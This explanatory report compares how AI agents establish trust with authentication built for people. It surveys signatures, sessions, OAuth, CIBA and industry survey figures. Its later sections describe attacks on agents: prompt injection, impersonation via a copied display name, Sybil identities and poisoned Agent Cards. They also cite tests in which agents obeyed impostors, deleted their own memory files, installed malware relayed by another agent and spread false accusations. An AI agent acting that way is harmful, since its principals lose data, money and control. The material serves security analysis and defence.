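# How AI Agents Establish Trust Quickly, Compared with Authentication Made for People

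## What an agent needs to know about a stranger

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and acts without a person approving each step. People and companies use agents to shop, book, negotiate and pay, and increasingly the other party is also an agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets a cardholder authorise an agent to complete purchases, opened in Australia in January 2026 (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). Two agents with different owners can now agree a price and settle it within seconds, with no earlier contact and nobody watching. Passwords and login sessions, the usual ways of establishing trust online, were designed for a person at a keyboard, and engineers are building other ways for agents.

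Suppose a buying agent has found a selling agent that offers what it needs for $200. It has never met the seller, and it has two seconds to decide whether to pay. An honest deal leaves the buyer $2 better off; an impostor takes the $200 and delivers nothing. If q is the probability that the seller is an impostor, the buyer's expected gain in dollars is

2(1 − q) − 200q

which is positive only when q is below 2/202, or 1 in 101. It takes a hundred honest deals to make up for one theft. If 2 sellers in 100 are impostors, the buyer loses about $2 on the average purchase, even though 98 of its 100 deals go well.

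The buyer here is the relying agent, the one that must decide whether to trust, and the seller is its counterparty. Each acts for a principal, the person or organisation it represents. The seller must also decide whether to trust the buyer, since the buyer may be spending somebody else's money.

### Four questions

The buyer would like answers to four questions. Who is this? For whom does it act? What software is it? Will it behave well?

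Confirming one fact about a stranger rarely confirms another. A seller can prove that it is the agent a well-known shop registered last month but have no authority to sell at this price. It can have that authority but run on a cheaper model than the shop advertises. Even if its identity, authority and model are all as claimed, it can still ship a broken product.

Engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes that a party is who or what it claims to be, from authorisation, which establishes what an identified party may do. Policy proposals ask for both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "traceable identity", so that others can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Neither establishes that the party will behave well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) deliberately separates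 credentials from evidence of reliability. A credential is a piece of data that a party presents to support a claim about itself. It shows who is acting and with what authority, while a separate profile carries a limited claim about reliability. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain that this separation is necessary because an agent with a valid credential can act outside its mandate immediately after the check, if a hostile text has rewritten its goals or a new version of the model behaves differently.

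Agents also need a common way to communicate. According to the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers discover one another's skills, exchange messages and manage shared tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic presented in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, connects an agent to tools and data sources. Even with a common protocol, the buyer needs another way to judge whether to believe the messages it receives. A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

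### Keys, signatures and challenges

Most technical methods of identifying a stranger start from a key pair, which is two large, mathematically linked numbers that an agent generates. The agent keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. It can use the private key to compute a signature for any message. Only the holder of the private key can produce that signature, but anyone with the public key can verify it. If someone changes a single character of the message, the check fails. If the keys are strong enough, working out the private key from the public key takes more computation than any attacker can perform.

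A signature alone says little about the present moment, because an eavesdropper can record it and send it again later. Challenge-and-response closes that hole:

1. The buyer picks a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the seller.
2. The seller signs the nonce with its private key, ideally together with the details of the request, so that nobody can carry the signature over to another deal.
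3. The buyer checks the signature against the seller's public key. If it fits, whoever produced the answer has the use of the private key now.

*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that meet across the internet, uses this kind of exchange so that each agent can test the other. Each nonce works only once and expires, and each private key stays inside an isolated part of the machine that does the signing.

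Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured about 0.15 milliseconds for checking a signature and its accompanying certificate, excluding network time. This leaves the buyer almost all of its two seconds. The exchange proves that the stranger controls a key, but the key alone doesn't identify the stranger. Any impostor can generate a new key pair and produce valid signatures with it. A certificate links the key to a name through a statement signed by an authority, and the buyer must then decide whether to trust that authority.

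### Four things that "identity" can mean

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that people call an agent's identity, because a remedy designed for one fails for another.

A model consists of its architecture and its weights, which are the numbers that training produced. It can be identified by a hash of the weights file, a short value that changes if anything in the file changes. Two rival shops that run the same downloaded model share this identity, so an agent cannot use it to tell them apart.

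A configured agent is a model plus its standing instructions (the system prompt), its persona and the tools it may use. A shop's sales assistant, with instructions on discounts and access to the stock list, is a different configured agent from the same model set up to answer complaints. A hash of the system prompt can be used to identify a configured agent.

The running process is one execution on one machine. A configured agent may run as thousands of processes at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent whose process receives a verifiable document that has its name on it and is valid for minutes.

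Delegated authority is what a principal has allowed the agent to do. The same work describes a token that names the human principal, the task, the permitted tools, the budget and an expiry date. Any of the other three identities can carry such a grant.

The buyer can identify the seller's software from its model and configuration, the particular instance from the running process, and the party the seller acts for from the delegated authority. No kind of identity lets the buyer predict how the seller will behave. A useful record has to combine several kinds of identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that it name the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope of its authority and the period of validity.

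### How an impostor gets through

Impersonation means passing as another agent, principal or model to gain trust or access. It takes six main forms, which do not all falsify the answer to the same question about a stranger.

| Form | What happens | Question it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | A thief signs with somebody else's private key | Who is this? For whom does it act? |
| Copied agent | Someone runs a duplicate of the agent, credentials included | Who is this? For whom does it act, if an outsider runs the copy? |
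| False claim | A party states a name or a principal, and nobody checks | Who is this? For whom does it act? |
| Substituted model | The agent keeps its name and key but runs on a different model | What software is it? |
| Many fake identities | One party poses as many independent ones | For whom does it act? Will it behave well? |
| Hijacked agent | Injected instructions steer a genuine agent | Will it behave well? |

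Challenge-and-response only tests whether an agent holds the private key, so a thief who has the key passes and inherits its reputation. Copying is harder to detect because every component may be genuine. A model file, a complete software package or a secret key can be duplicated without limit, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that no cryptographic mark distinguishes the copies from the original. An owner may also deliberately run hundreds of instances on one credential to inflate its weight in a vote or a rating.

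Making a false claim takes no technical skill. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the tester and the agent had already been talking, the agent checked the underlying user ID and refused. The tester then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier refusal. There it accepted the name and began to respond to privileged requests, including one to shut down.

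A provider can profit by substituting a cheaper model for an expensive one if users can't tell the difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models, for deceptive claims about which models they run. Such providers frequently switch models without notice, so a correct answer about which model is running may be wrong a week later.

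Nguyen and Husain tested which check stops which attack. They simulated a federation of organisations whose agents hold signed certificates, then switched on the defences one at a time, with 75 trials for most attacks at each step. With no defence, the system stopped a caller without a key in 20 percent of trials, and only because the language model happened to refuse. Requiring a signature raised that to 100 percent. Against a swapped model, the signature and certificate checks achieved nothing: the stop rate stayed at 0 until the system also compared the running model with the approved one, and then went to 100 percent. The replacement simply did its job, so its conduct gave nothing away. (Their case of a "stolen certificate" involved a certificate from an authority outside the federation; they did not test a stolen private key.)

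None of the checks in the simulation did much to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a web page, message or document that an agent reads while working, and the agent follows them. The stop rate was 51 percent with no defence and 52 percent with all of them, and both figures reflect only how often the models refused. The rate ranged from 0 percent on two models to 93 percent on another. All five models were small or old by late 2026, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The reason the checks failed still applies, because a hijacked seller has its own key, its real principal and its approved software.

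A Sybil attack, in which one party uses many fake identities, also gets past checks that examine each identity separately. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a swarm of agents that are all individually valid. Reid and colleagues give an example in which a party registers identities A to D, has A, B and C report good dealings with D, and then approaches a buyer as D. Each identity can sign for itself, but the buyer does not learn that all four share a principal, so it mistakes one party's opinion of itself for three independent recommendations.

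### Three settings for a meeting

How much the buyer must find out for itself depends on where it meets the seller. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two agents in them share.

When one organisation runs every agent, trust is based on provenance. The organisation set up the agents, chose their models and permissions, and can inspect or stop any of them. A purchasing agent that orders from the same organisation's warehouse agent has little need to ask who that agent acts for. Developers can rely on this too heavily. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that recognise an agent only by its place in the workflow. These systems accept any process that responds at the right point as the legitimate agent, and the substitution is easiest when a failed step runs again. The pattern appeared in 52.4 percent of the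 recorded runs examined.

In a federation, trust is mediated. Several organisations agree on rules, or a marketplace operator sets them. The two agents may be strangers, but their principals know each other or have at least signed up with the same operator. Nguyen and Husain have pairs of organisations exchange only the public keys of their certificate authorities beforehand. An agent of either organisation can then check the credentials of the other's agent at first contact. Neither side can normally see how the other's agent is built or what it is running. Rules can limit the resulting harm, for instance through a waiting period in which a principal can cancel, or through a dispute procedure, though disputes move at human speed. If the buyer in the example got the money back in half of all frauds, it could tolerate one impostor among 51 sellers instead of one among 101.

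On the open internet, no prior arrangement binds the two agents. The buyer may not know which principal stands behind the seller, or even whether the seller is an AI agent. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, similarly distinguish closed systems under unified control from open networks of agents from many developers, which in their view need an infrastructure that trusts no party by default. For Reid and colleagues, trust in the open setting is either "verified or absent". They argue that watching the seller's behaviour is a poor substitute for verification, because evidence builds up only over several dealings and a hostile agent can fake good conduct. They advise treating every counterparty as a possible adversary. An organisation can then restrict its own agent so tightly that a deception does little harm, or adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation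 and look for others that have done the same.

Technical standards exist for the second course, but no widely trusted body yet issues the credentials to agents. A buyer on the open internet can therefore verify a seller's signature but has no trusted source to confirm whose key made it. Websites had the same problem until Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate authority, became close to universal.

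## Why login methods made for people fit agents badly

Websites have identified people over the internet for decades, and many companies now have their agents log in the same way. The main US rules for identifying people online are the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies and other organisations may follow. The guidelines define a person as a natural person. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the third edition took the current title partly so that later editions could cover devices and machines, but the current fourth edition does not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication. An organisation that applies these rules to agents is using them for something they were not written to cover.

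### Passwords, devices and bodies

NIST accepts three kinds of evidence, called factors: something a person knows, something they have and something they are.

A password is something a person knows. To protect against guessing, NIST requires a service that relies on a password alone to set a minimum of 15 characters and to disable the password after at most 100 wrong attempts in a row. An agent can use a password far too long to guess, but the password has to be stored in a file or in the text that the model reads. Every copy of the agent then has it, and injected instructions may get the agent to repeat it to a stranger. The agent also sends the same password at each login, so anyone who records it once can reuse it.

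A phone or a security key is something a person has, and its owner soon notices if it is stolen, but a thief can copy a private key and leave the original in place. At the highest of its three assurance levels, NIST prohibits exportable keys, which software could copy elsewhere. It treats a key as exportable unless protected hardware generates, stores and uses it. An agent can meet that standard if its server has the right hardware, but the key is then tied to that server. When the operator restarts the agent on another machine, the agent must get a new key or reach the old one over the network, which requires another credential.

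Fingerprint and face recognition identify people by their bodies, and an agent has no body to measure. Even for people, NIST allows these methods only together with a physical device, partly because fingerprints and faces aren't secret (anyone can photograph a face). NIST also requires that the system wrongly match no more than one stranger in 10,000. Otsuka and colleagues reject identifying an agent by its behaviour instead, because the same prompt can lead it to act differently on different occasions. Other researchers have tried this, and a later section describes their results.

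Agents also lose much of the benefit of combining authentication factors. To get into an account protected by a password and a phone, a thief usually has to learn the password and also steal the phone or get past it by deception. If an agent stores its password and key on the same machine, a single break-in gives the thief both. GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* reports that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST sees non-human identities as perhaps the field's next great challenge and says multifactor authentication means something very different for a machine.

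At its highest level, NIST also requires evidence that the person means to log in each time, which it calls authentication intent. Pressing a button on a security key provides this evidence, because malware on the laptop can't press the button. But an agent is also software, so if it can complete the login unaided, malware in the same position probably can too. Requiring someone to press the button prevents this, but then the agent can't work alone.

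### Sessions and the cost of a theft

After a login, the service normally starts a session by giving the person's browser a secret, usually in a cookie. Requests that carry the secret need no further login. The secret is typically a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. NIST's *Session Management* calls sessions preferable to constant logins because people tire of proving themselves and find workarounds. Agents don't tire, and Nguyen and Husain's signature check took only about 0.15 milliseconds, so an agent could prove itself with every request.

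NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* limits how long a session may last before the person must log in again. The recommended maximum is 30 days at the lowest level and 24 hours at the middle one, where a session should also end after an hour of inactivity. At the highest level, a session must end within 12 hours and should end after 15 minutes of inactivity. According to NIST, logging in again is meant to confirm that the person hasn't walked away without logging out.

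An agent's activity is weak evidence that its principal is still there. An agent that checks a price every ten minutes keeps a session active all day, though its principal may have left in the morning. An agent that waits two days for a supplier's reply loses its session while doing exactly what its principal wanted. Otsuka and colleagues point out that some agents start and finish in less time than an ordinary session lasts. If an agent finishes in 20 seconds and nobody closes its 12-hour session, the agent no longer needs the session, but a thief could use it for the remaining hours.

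Speed makes the theft more expensive as well. Suppose that a thief steals a session secret at a random moment of its life and nobody revokes it, that is, withdraws it early. On average the thief has half the lifetime left. If the secret lasts for a time L and the thief can take r actions per unit of time, the expected number of actions is

rL/2

| Lifetime of the stolen credential | Average time left | Actions at one a minute | Actions at one a second |
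|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 21,600 | 1,296,000 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 720 | 43,200 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 360 | 21,600 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 | 150 |

A person takes roughly one action a minute, while software can easily take one a second. At an agent's pace, the strictest session in the guidelines allows as many actions as the loosest session allows at a person's pace. To limit an agent to the 720 actions a person could take in the strictest session, the session would have to end after 12 minutes.

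These are averages, and a thief who takes the secret right after login has twice as long. The inactivity limit doesn't help, because a busy thief keeps the session active. Short lifetimes don't help much against an intruder who stays on the agent's machine and takes each new token as it arrives. If each action is a $200 purchase, even 150 actions cost $30,000. One remedy in the next section is a token that works only with a fresh signature from the agent's private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

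A stolen token can spread damage from one company to another. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes a 2026 case in which an employee of the web-hosting company Vercel adopted an outside AI tool and gave it broad access. Credential-stealing malware later compromised the tool's maker, and the attackers could then use a token that Vercel's systems trusted to reach internal systems and customers' environments.

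### Where SAML, OAuth and CIBA need a person

Three standards for logging in and granting access come up repeatedly in the debate about agents. Each needs a person at a different point.

SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) lets an employee use many services with one company login. In its usual form it works through a browser:

1. The employee opens a service, which redirects the browser to the employer's identity provider, the system that holds staff accounts.
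2. The employee logs in there, typically with a password and a phone.
3. The identity provider signs a statement that names the employee, and the browser carries it back to the service.
4. The service checks the signature and sets a cookie, which starts a session.

Any program can check the signed statement, but two other steps fit agents badly. In the second step, an agent would need the employee's password and phone codes, and in the fourth, it receives a session meant for someone sitting at a browser. Otsuka and colleagues rate SAML as architecturally incompatible with agents for these reasons. It can also be hard to revoke an agent's access afterwards. NIST notes that the sessions at the identity provider and the service end independently, so an employer who ends the identity provider's session may leave the agent active in the service.

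OAuth 2.0 deals with a different task. It lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password, for example when a travel app asks to read a calendar:

1. The app sends the person's browser to an authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The person logs in and sees a consent screen that names the app and the permissions.
3. If the person agrees, the server sends the browser back to the app with a short-lived code.
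4. The app exchanges the code for an access token. The newer OAuth 2.1, which MCP has adopted, also makes the app prove that it started the request, so that a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
5. The app presents the token with each request to the calendar service.

OAuth 2.1 works well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and its principal is present, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards. OAuth 2.1 may fall short when the agent crosses into other organisations, works alone for long periods or serves several people at once.

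In the second step, the person consents to a list of permissions, and the agent decides later how to use them. When a person clicks "send" in a mail program, the click shows what they want. An agent may have to infer that from a forwarded email thread or a photograph of an invoice, and permission to send mail also allows it to send the wrong message. The person may have left by the time the agent acts. NIST forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that the person is present, because the token can remain valid long after they leave.

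OAuth also fits badly when one agent delegates work to another. The basic flow covers one grant from one person to one application. If a travel agent passes its token to a second agent that books hotels, the hotel agent receives every permission the first one had, and the calendar service cannot tell them apart. South calls for tokens that identify both the person and the agent acting for them. Otherwise the agent impersonates the person, and nobody can tell afterwards which of the two did what.

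CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) removes the browser and lets the person be somewhere else. Otsuka and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The agent sends its request directly to the identity provider.
2. The identity provider pushes a prompt to a device that the person registered earlier, usually a phone.
3. The person approves or refuses on the phone.
4. If the person approves, the identity provider issues a token to the agent.

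An agent can thus ask for permission days after its principal last logged in. But someone still has to respond on their phone, and the buying agent in the earlier example had only two seconds. Frequent requests are also a problem. An agent that takes one action a second takes 3,600 an hour. If 1 in 100 needs approval, its principal gets 36 prompts an hour. Ten such agents would send a prompt every ten seconds on average.

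People who face that many prompts stop reading them. South expects people to face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex. For phone logins, NIST no longer accepts the method in which a person compares two codes and taps "approve", because people tap without comparing. Attackers exploited this by sending repeated prompts until the victim approved one to make the prompts stop. A person must now transfer a code from one device to the other, which shows that they are taking part in the login. CIBA is meant for people who aren't taking part, so requiring them to transfer a code would bring back the constraint that CIBA removes. The alternative to approving each request is to approve a wide range of actions in advance, which gives the agent more authority than most of its tasks need.

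None of the three flows works for two strangers, because each relies on an existing relationship. The employee has an account with the identity provider, and the person has one with the calendar service. A buying agent on the open internet has no account with the seller, and there may be no identity provider that both recognise. The flows also mainly identify the party asking for access, but two trading agents need to check each other. On the web, the site proves its domain name with a certificate, and the person judges whether it is the right site. *InterSAGE* notes that such a certificate does not show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment.

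### What organisations do in practice

Most figures on current practice come from surveys paid for by companies that sell identity or security software. These surveys mainly cover agents that a company runs itself, and contain little data on interactions between parties with no prior relationship.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In 52 percent of their organisations, agents used workload identities, which belong to a running program. In 43 percent they used shared service accounts, and in 31 percent they used a human user's identity. The figures total more than 100 percent because many organisations evidently use several methods. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

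An earlier survey by the same industry body found a higher figure for passwords. Another vendor, Strata Identity, funded the survey, which collected 285 responses in September and October 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Of the respondents, 44 percent used or planned to use static API keys, fixed strings that a program sends when it calls a service, and 43 percent used or planned to use a username and password. Because the second figure includes plans, the share using passwords at the time was probably below 43 percent. Strata Identity's own account of the results leaves out the plans and presents both figures as how agents "are being authenticated". It also gives a figure of 35 percent for shared service accounts.

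Postman, which makes tools for working with APIs, ran a much larger survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. According to Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*, a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production. About three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other programs, and about four in ten hadn't worked out how agents' credentials should work. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, also reports the quarter and the four in ten, apparently from the same survey, so the two reports don't count as separate evidence.

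Otsuka and colleagues quote more exact figures, with 45.6 percent of organisations running agents on shared API keys and 21.9 percent treating agents as independent identities. They took these figures from another publication, and the original survey is uncertain, so the decimals deserve little weight.

Agents sometimes borrow people's logins without the company having decided to allow it. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey by a seller of login software, found that 16 percent of workers had shared login credentials or passwords with an AI tool or agent.

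The surveys' questions differ too much to give one reliable percentage, but shared and borrowed credentials are common in all of them. These credentials make a theft worse in two ways. A static key may have no expiry date, so the thief can use it until somebody notices. At one action a second, a week's delay allows 604,800 actions. If several agents share the key, withdrawing it also stops the legitimate agents, so the owner has a reason to hesitate. In the January survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a third of organisations didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, so they could not have worked out their own exposure.

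Borrowed identities also make records of who did what unreliable. In the same survey, 68 percent of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. If an agent pays an impostor from an employee's account, the log may show only that the employee paid.

### How much of this is new

Programs authenticated to each other long before they were called agents. Servers have used certificates with one another since the 1990s, and OAuth 2.0 includes the client credentials grant, which lets a program get a token with its own credentials and no human involvement. *InterSAGE* describes OAuth as a standard for human principals, which is true of the consent flow but too broad for OAuth as a whole.

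Flanagan (2026) makes a similar point in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan found much of the meeting's discussion about agents not particularly new, because the standards community has worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades. Flanagan thinks AI mainly makes the poorly solved parts come up faster and on a larger scale. South also treats an agent that calls an outside service as a client application like any other, for which existing practice is a good starting point.

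This reply answers much of the criticism. An agent that can have its own key does not need a fingerprint, browser or memorised password, and a company that gives it an employee's login has usually done so for convenience, even though another method already existed. Most of the failures described above come from browser login and the habit of extending it to software.

Some difficulties remain even when every agent has its own key, including that an agent's requests are hard to predict. When a conventional payroll program presents a valid key, its requests are fairly predictable because an engineer wrote them in advance. An agent chooses its requests as it goes, partly based on text that strangers wrote, so a valid key is much less useful for predicting what it will request next.

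Another problem is that agents meeting for the first time haven't exchanged keys or agreed on permissions. Engineers usually do this before connecting two companies' systems, and it can take days. MCP's dynamic client registration was meant to address this by letting any client sign up with a server and receive credentials on the spot. South calls this a critical security flaw because it produces large numbers of anonymous clients.

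Agents also create other agents while they work. Flanagan admits that the standards community has not always distinguished precisely between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running instance. The difference mattered less when a company ran a few stable copies of a program. If an agent starts 50 short-lived subagents, each with part of the task, a service may need to identify which one is calling and determine how much of the original authority it has.

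Human logins won't disappear even if better credentials become common. Some agents operate a browser as a person would, reading the screen and clicking buttons. According to South, these agents bypass the controls that services place on their APIs. Even if a shop has set up separate access for agents, an agent may still log in through the shop's front page with its principal's password.

Stronger identification also reduces the principal's privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every service can link the agent to that person, the services could together work out far more than a list of visited websites would reveal. Flanagan points out that a service can sometimes establish an agent's authority without learning who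 granted it. This is rarely possible when the agent logs in to the person's own account.

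## When the language model itself judges who is speaking

The quickest way for the buying agent to decide about a seller is to have its language model read what the seller sends, such as a message, a name or a self-description. The agent can then trust or refuse the seller in the time the model takes to write one reply. The agents need no keys, shared provider or earlier contact. However, an impostor can pass this check just by writing what an honest seller would write.

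Bayes' rule gives the amount that the buyer learns from a message:

odds of an impostor after reading = odds before × P(message | impostor) / P(message | honest seller)

In the earlier example, 2 sellers in 100 were impostors, or odds of 1 to 49, and buying paid off only at odds below 1 to 100. The buyer therefore needs a message that an impostor is less than about half as likely to send as an honest seller is. Modest evidence is enough, so the model may catch a clumsy fraudster. But if impostors copy an honest seller's message word for word, both are equally likely to send it, and the odds stay at 1 to 49 however carefully the model reads. A signed nonce is stronger evidence because an impostor without the key has almost no chance of producing it.

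### Claims and content arrive as the same text

A language model receives its operator's instructions, its principal's requests, web pages and messages from other agents as a single stream of text. The surrounding software labels each part with its source, and developers train models to obey some sources and treat others only as information. This protects the agent only if the model keeps track of the labels.

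Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a text sounds. They placed identical web text under five labels: system instructions, user messages, the model's own reasoning, its replies and tool output. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the labels apart. Since the text never varied, the probes could only learn how the label changed the activations.

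The researchers next applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. When the labels were correct, the probes assigned passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The average was 83 percent without any labels and 85 percent when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. These figures come from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but other models showed the same pattern.

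This confusion also correlated with successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a secret file through planted instructions, the success rate was 2 percent where the probes showed the least confusion about the source and 70 percent where they showed the most. A stranger's message that sounds like the principal can therefore gain some of the principal's authority, even when the software has labelled it correctly.

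Newer models did better, but not well enough to rely on. In a chat test, an attack based on imitated style succeeded in 17 to 52 percent of trials on three GPT-5 models, compared with more than 80 percent on o4-mini and two gpt-oss models. Ye and colleagues suspect that much of the resistance in current models comes from recognising familiar attacks, which would not help against a new one. They cite tests in which human attackers almost always succeeded against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. The GPT-5 models are old by late 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

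### Requests from another agent

If models can't reliably tell who is speaking, it matters whether they trust other agents more or less than people. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 18 models released between late 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers tried three ways of getting each model to install a malicious program. Seventeen models installed it at least once when a user asked directly, 15 when the instruction was hidden in a document they retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on.

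The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy. A model counted as vulnerable if it failed once in up to 18 attempts. Only Llama 4 had refused the user every time, so the contrast between users and agents rests on that model alone. Three models had resisted the document. Unlike the other models tested, the receiving agent had only one task, which was to carry out the calling agent's instructions. It may have obeyed for that reason rather than because the request came from an AI.

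A larger and more recent experiment, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It gave 24 models 504 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. Each request came in two versions, one of which stated that the requester was an AI agent. That statement roughly doubled the odds of refusal (the number of refusals divided by the number of other answers). On 192 requests that models often refuse but that shift no power, it raised the odds by a factor of about 1.4. The gap between the two versions of the power requests was larger for more capable models.

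The two results are compatible. Martorell's models were general assistants hearing from a stranger, while Lupinacci's receiving agents were subordinates in a team. Position itself seems to matter. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents given a lower status complied with unsafe requests from higher-status agents more often than the reverse. But an agent's status in such a conversation is only a line of text, and so is its statement that it is an agent. An agent that expects a refusal can leave that statement out, and Martorell and colleagues note that their result could give agents a reason to pose as people.

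Wariness about power does not extend to everything else. *PowerBench* cites El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) on why models leak more personal data to agents than to humans. Its own tests used single messages with the models' reasoning switched off, so an agent that works with tools over a long exchange may behave differently.

Obedience within a team of agents can also spread a deception from one agent to the others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes teams in which subordinate agents carry out a coordinator's instructions without checking them independently. Once an attacker has taken over one agent, that agent can pass hostile instructions to the others in its normal messages. Encrypting the connection between the agents doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to break into it.

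### False names in a live test

*Agents of Chaos* describes researchers' attempts over two weeks to mislead six agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent described earlier, which accepted an impostor using its owner's display name in a new private channel, ran on Kimi. On the impostor's instructions, it also deleted the files that held its memory and operating rules, changed its name and handed over administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

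Cruder claims failed. One tester sent an agent more than 14 variations of messages disguised as system commands and administrator overrides. The agent refused them all, replying that fake authority tags don't grant authority. It could refuse because the requests themselves looked suspicious, whereas the false owner's name was convincing because nothing about it looked wrong.

Two Claude agents also had to decide between rival claims to the same identity. A researcher emailed them from an unfamiliar address, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. To confirm, they messaged the owner's Discord account to ask whether it was still him and accepted the yes as proof, although an impostor controlling the account would have given the same answer.

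The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. One agent declined, saying that accepting would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". The reasoning was sound, but it would also have shut out a real owner who had lost his accounts. The agents had no source of evidence outside the disputed accounts, and a better model would not have had one either.

### When agents vouch for each other

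The two Claude agents also compared notes, and one of them welcomed their agreement as "good redundancy". But both had relied on the same Discord account, so if a thief had controlled it, both would have been wrong.

The value of a second opinion depends on this kind of independence. Suppose an agent checks sellers properly, and vouches for every honest one and, by mistake, for 1 impostor in 10. Its endorsement lowers the odds that a seller is an impostor from 1:49 to 1:490. If a second agent checks independently and also vouches for the seller, the odds fall to 1:4,900. If both agents only repeat what the same third party told them, the second endorsement adds nothing.

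Two compromised agents are even worse than one, because when the buyer asks A and B about each other, each can tell the buyer that the other is reliable. An attacker can arrange this for any two agents it controls, so impostors are as likely as honest sellers to get these recommendations, and the odds remain at 1 to 49. As in the Sybil attack described earlier, valid signatures would not show the buyer that one party controls both agents. The Discord episode is only indirect evidence about this danger, because neither agent had been compromised.

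Exchanging opinions can still help. In another episode in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher separately asked both Claude agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When they later read each other's summaries, the one that had refused warned the other that the request resembled social engineering, and they agreed on a stricter policy. But agents can also spread false warnings this way. After the two-week test, a researcher posing as an owner told one of the Kimi agents that a named, apparently invented person was dangerous, and the agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list.

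### Winning work with a flattering description

A malicious agent may not need a false name. In the A2A protocol, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a short file with its name, address, abilities and a description it wrote itself. Another agent can give several cards to its language model and let the model choose which agent gets a task.

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* shows that a model can choose a hostile agent because of how that agent describes itself. A tester in the company's SpiderLabs security team set up four dummy agents: one to repeat text, one for the weather, one for currency conversion and a hostile one named RogueAgent. RogueAgent's card described it as good at everything and included an instruction always to choose it. The tester then asked what one pound was worth in dollars. The model identified the currency agent as the most appropriate in its written reasoning, but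 chose RogueAgent because of its supposed versatility and priority.

The winner of such a contest receives the user's data and can return a false exchange rate. The demonstration was a single question to an unnamed model, so it shows that the trick can work but not how often it does. The card also contained both an exaggeration and an explicit instruction, and either could have influenced the model's choice.

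Other security researchers have found the same weakness. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) simulated a delegation in which text in a card led the delegating agent to send a user's personal data to an attacker. *One Agent to Rule Them All* traces the problem to inserting an outside agent's card into the delegating agent's instructions. Software could label the card as untrusted, but the model may ignore the label, as the probes showed. According to Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*, A2A has supported signed cards since version 0.3 but does not require them. A signature would show who wrote the description, but the writer could still exaggerate.

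### Moving the check into ordinary code

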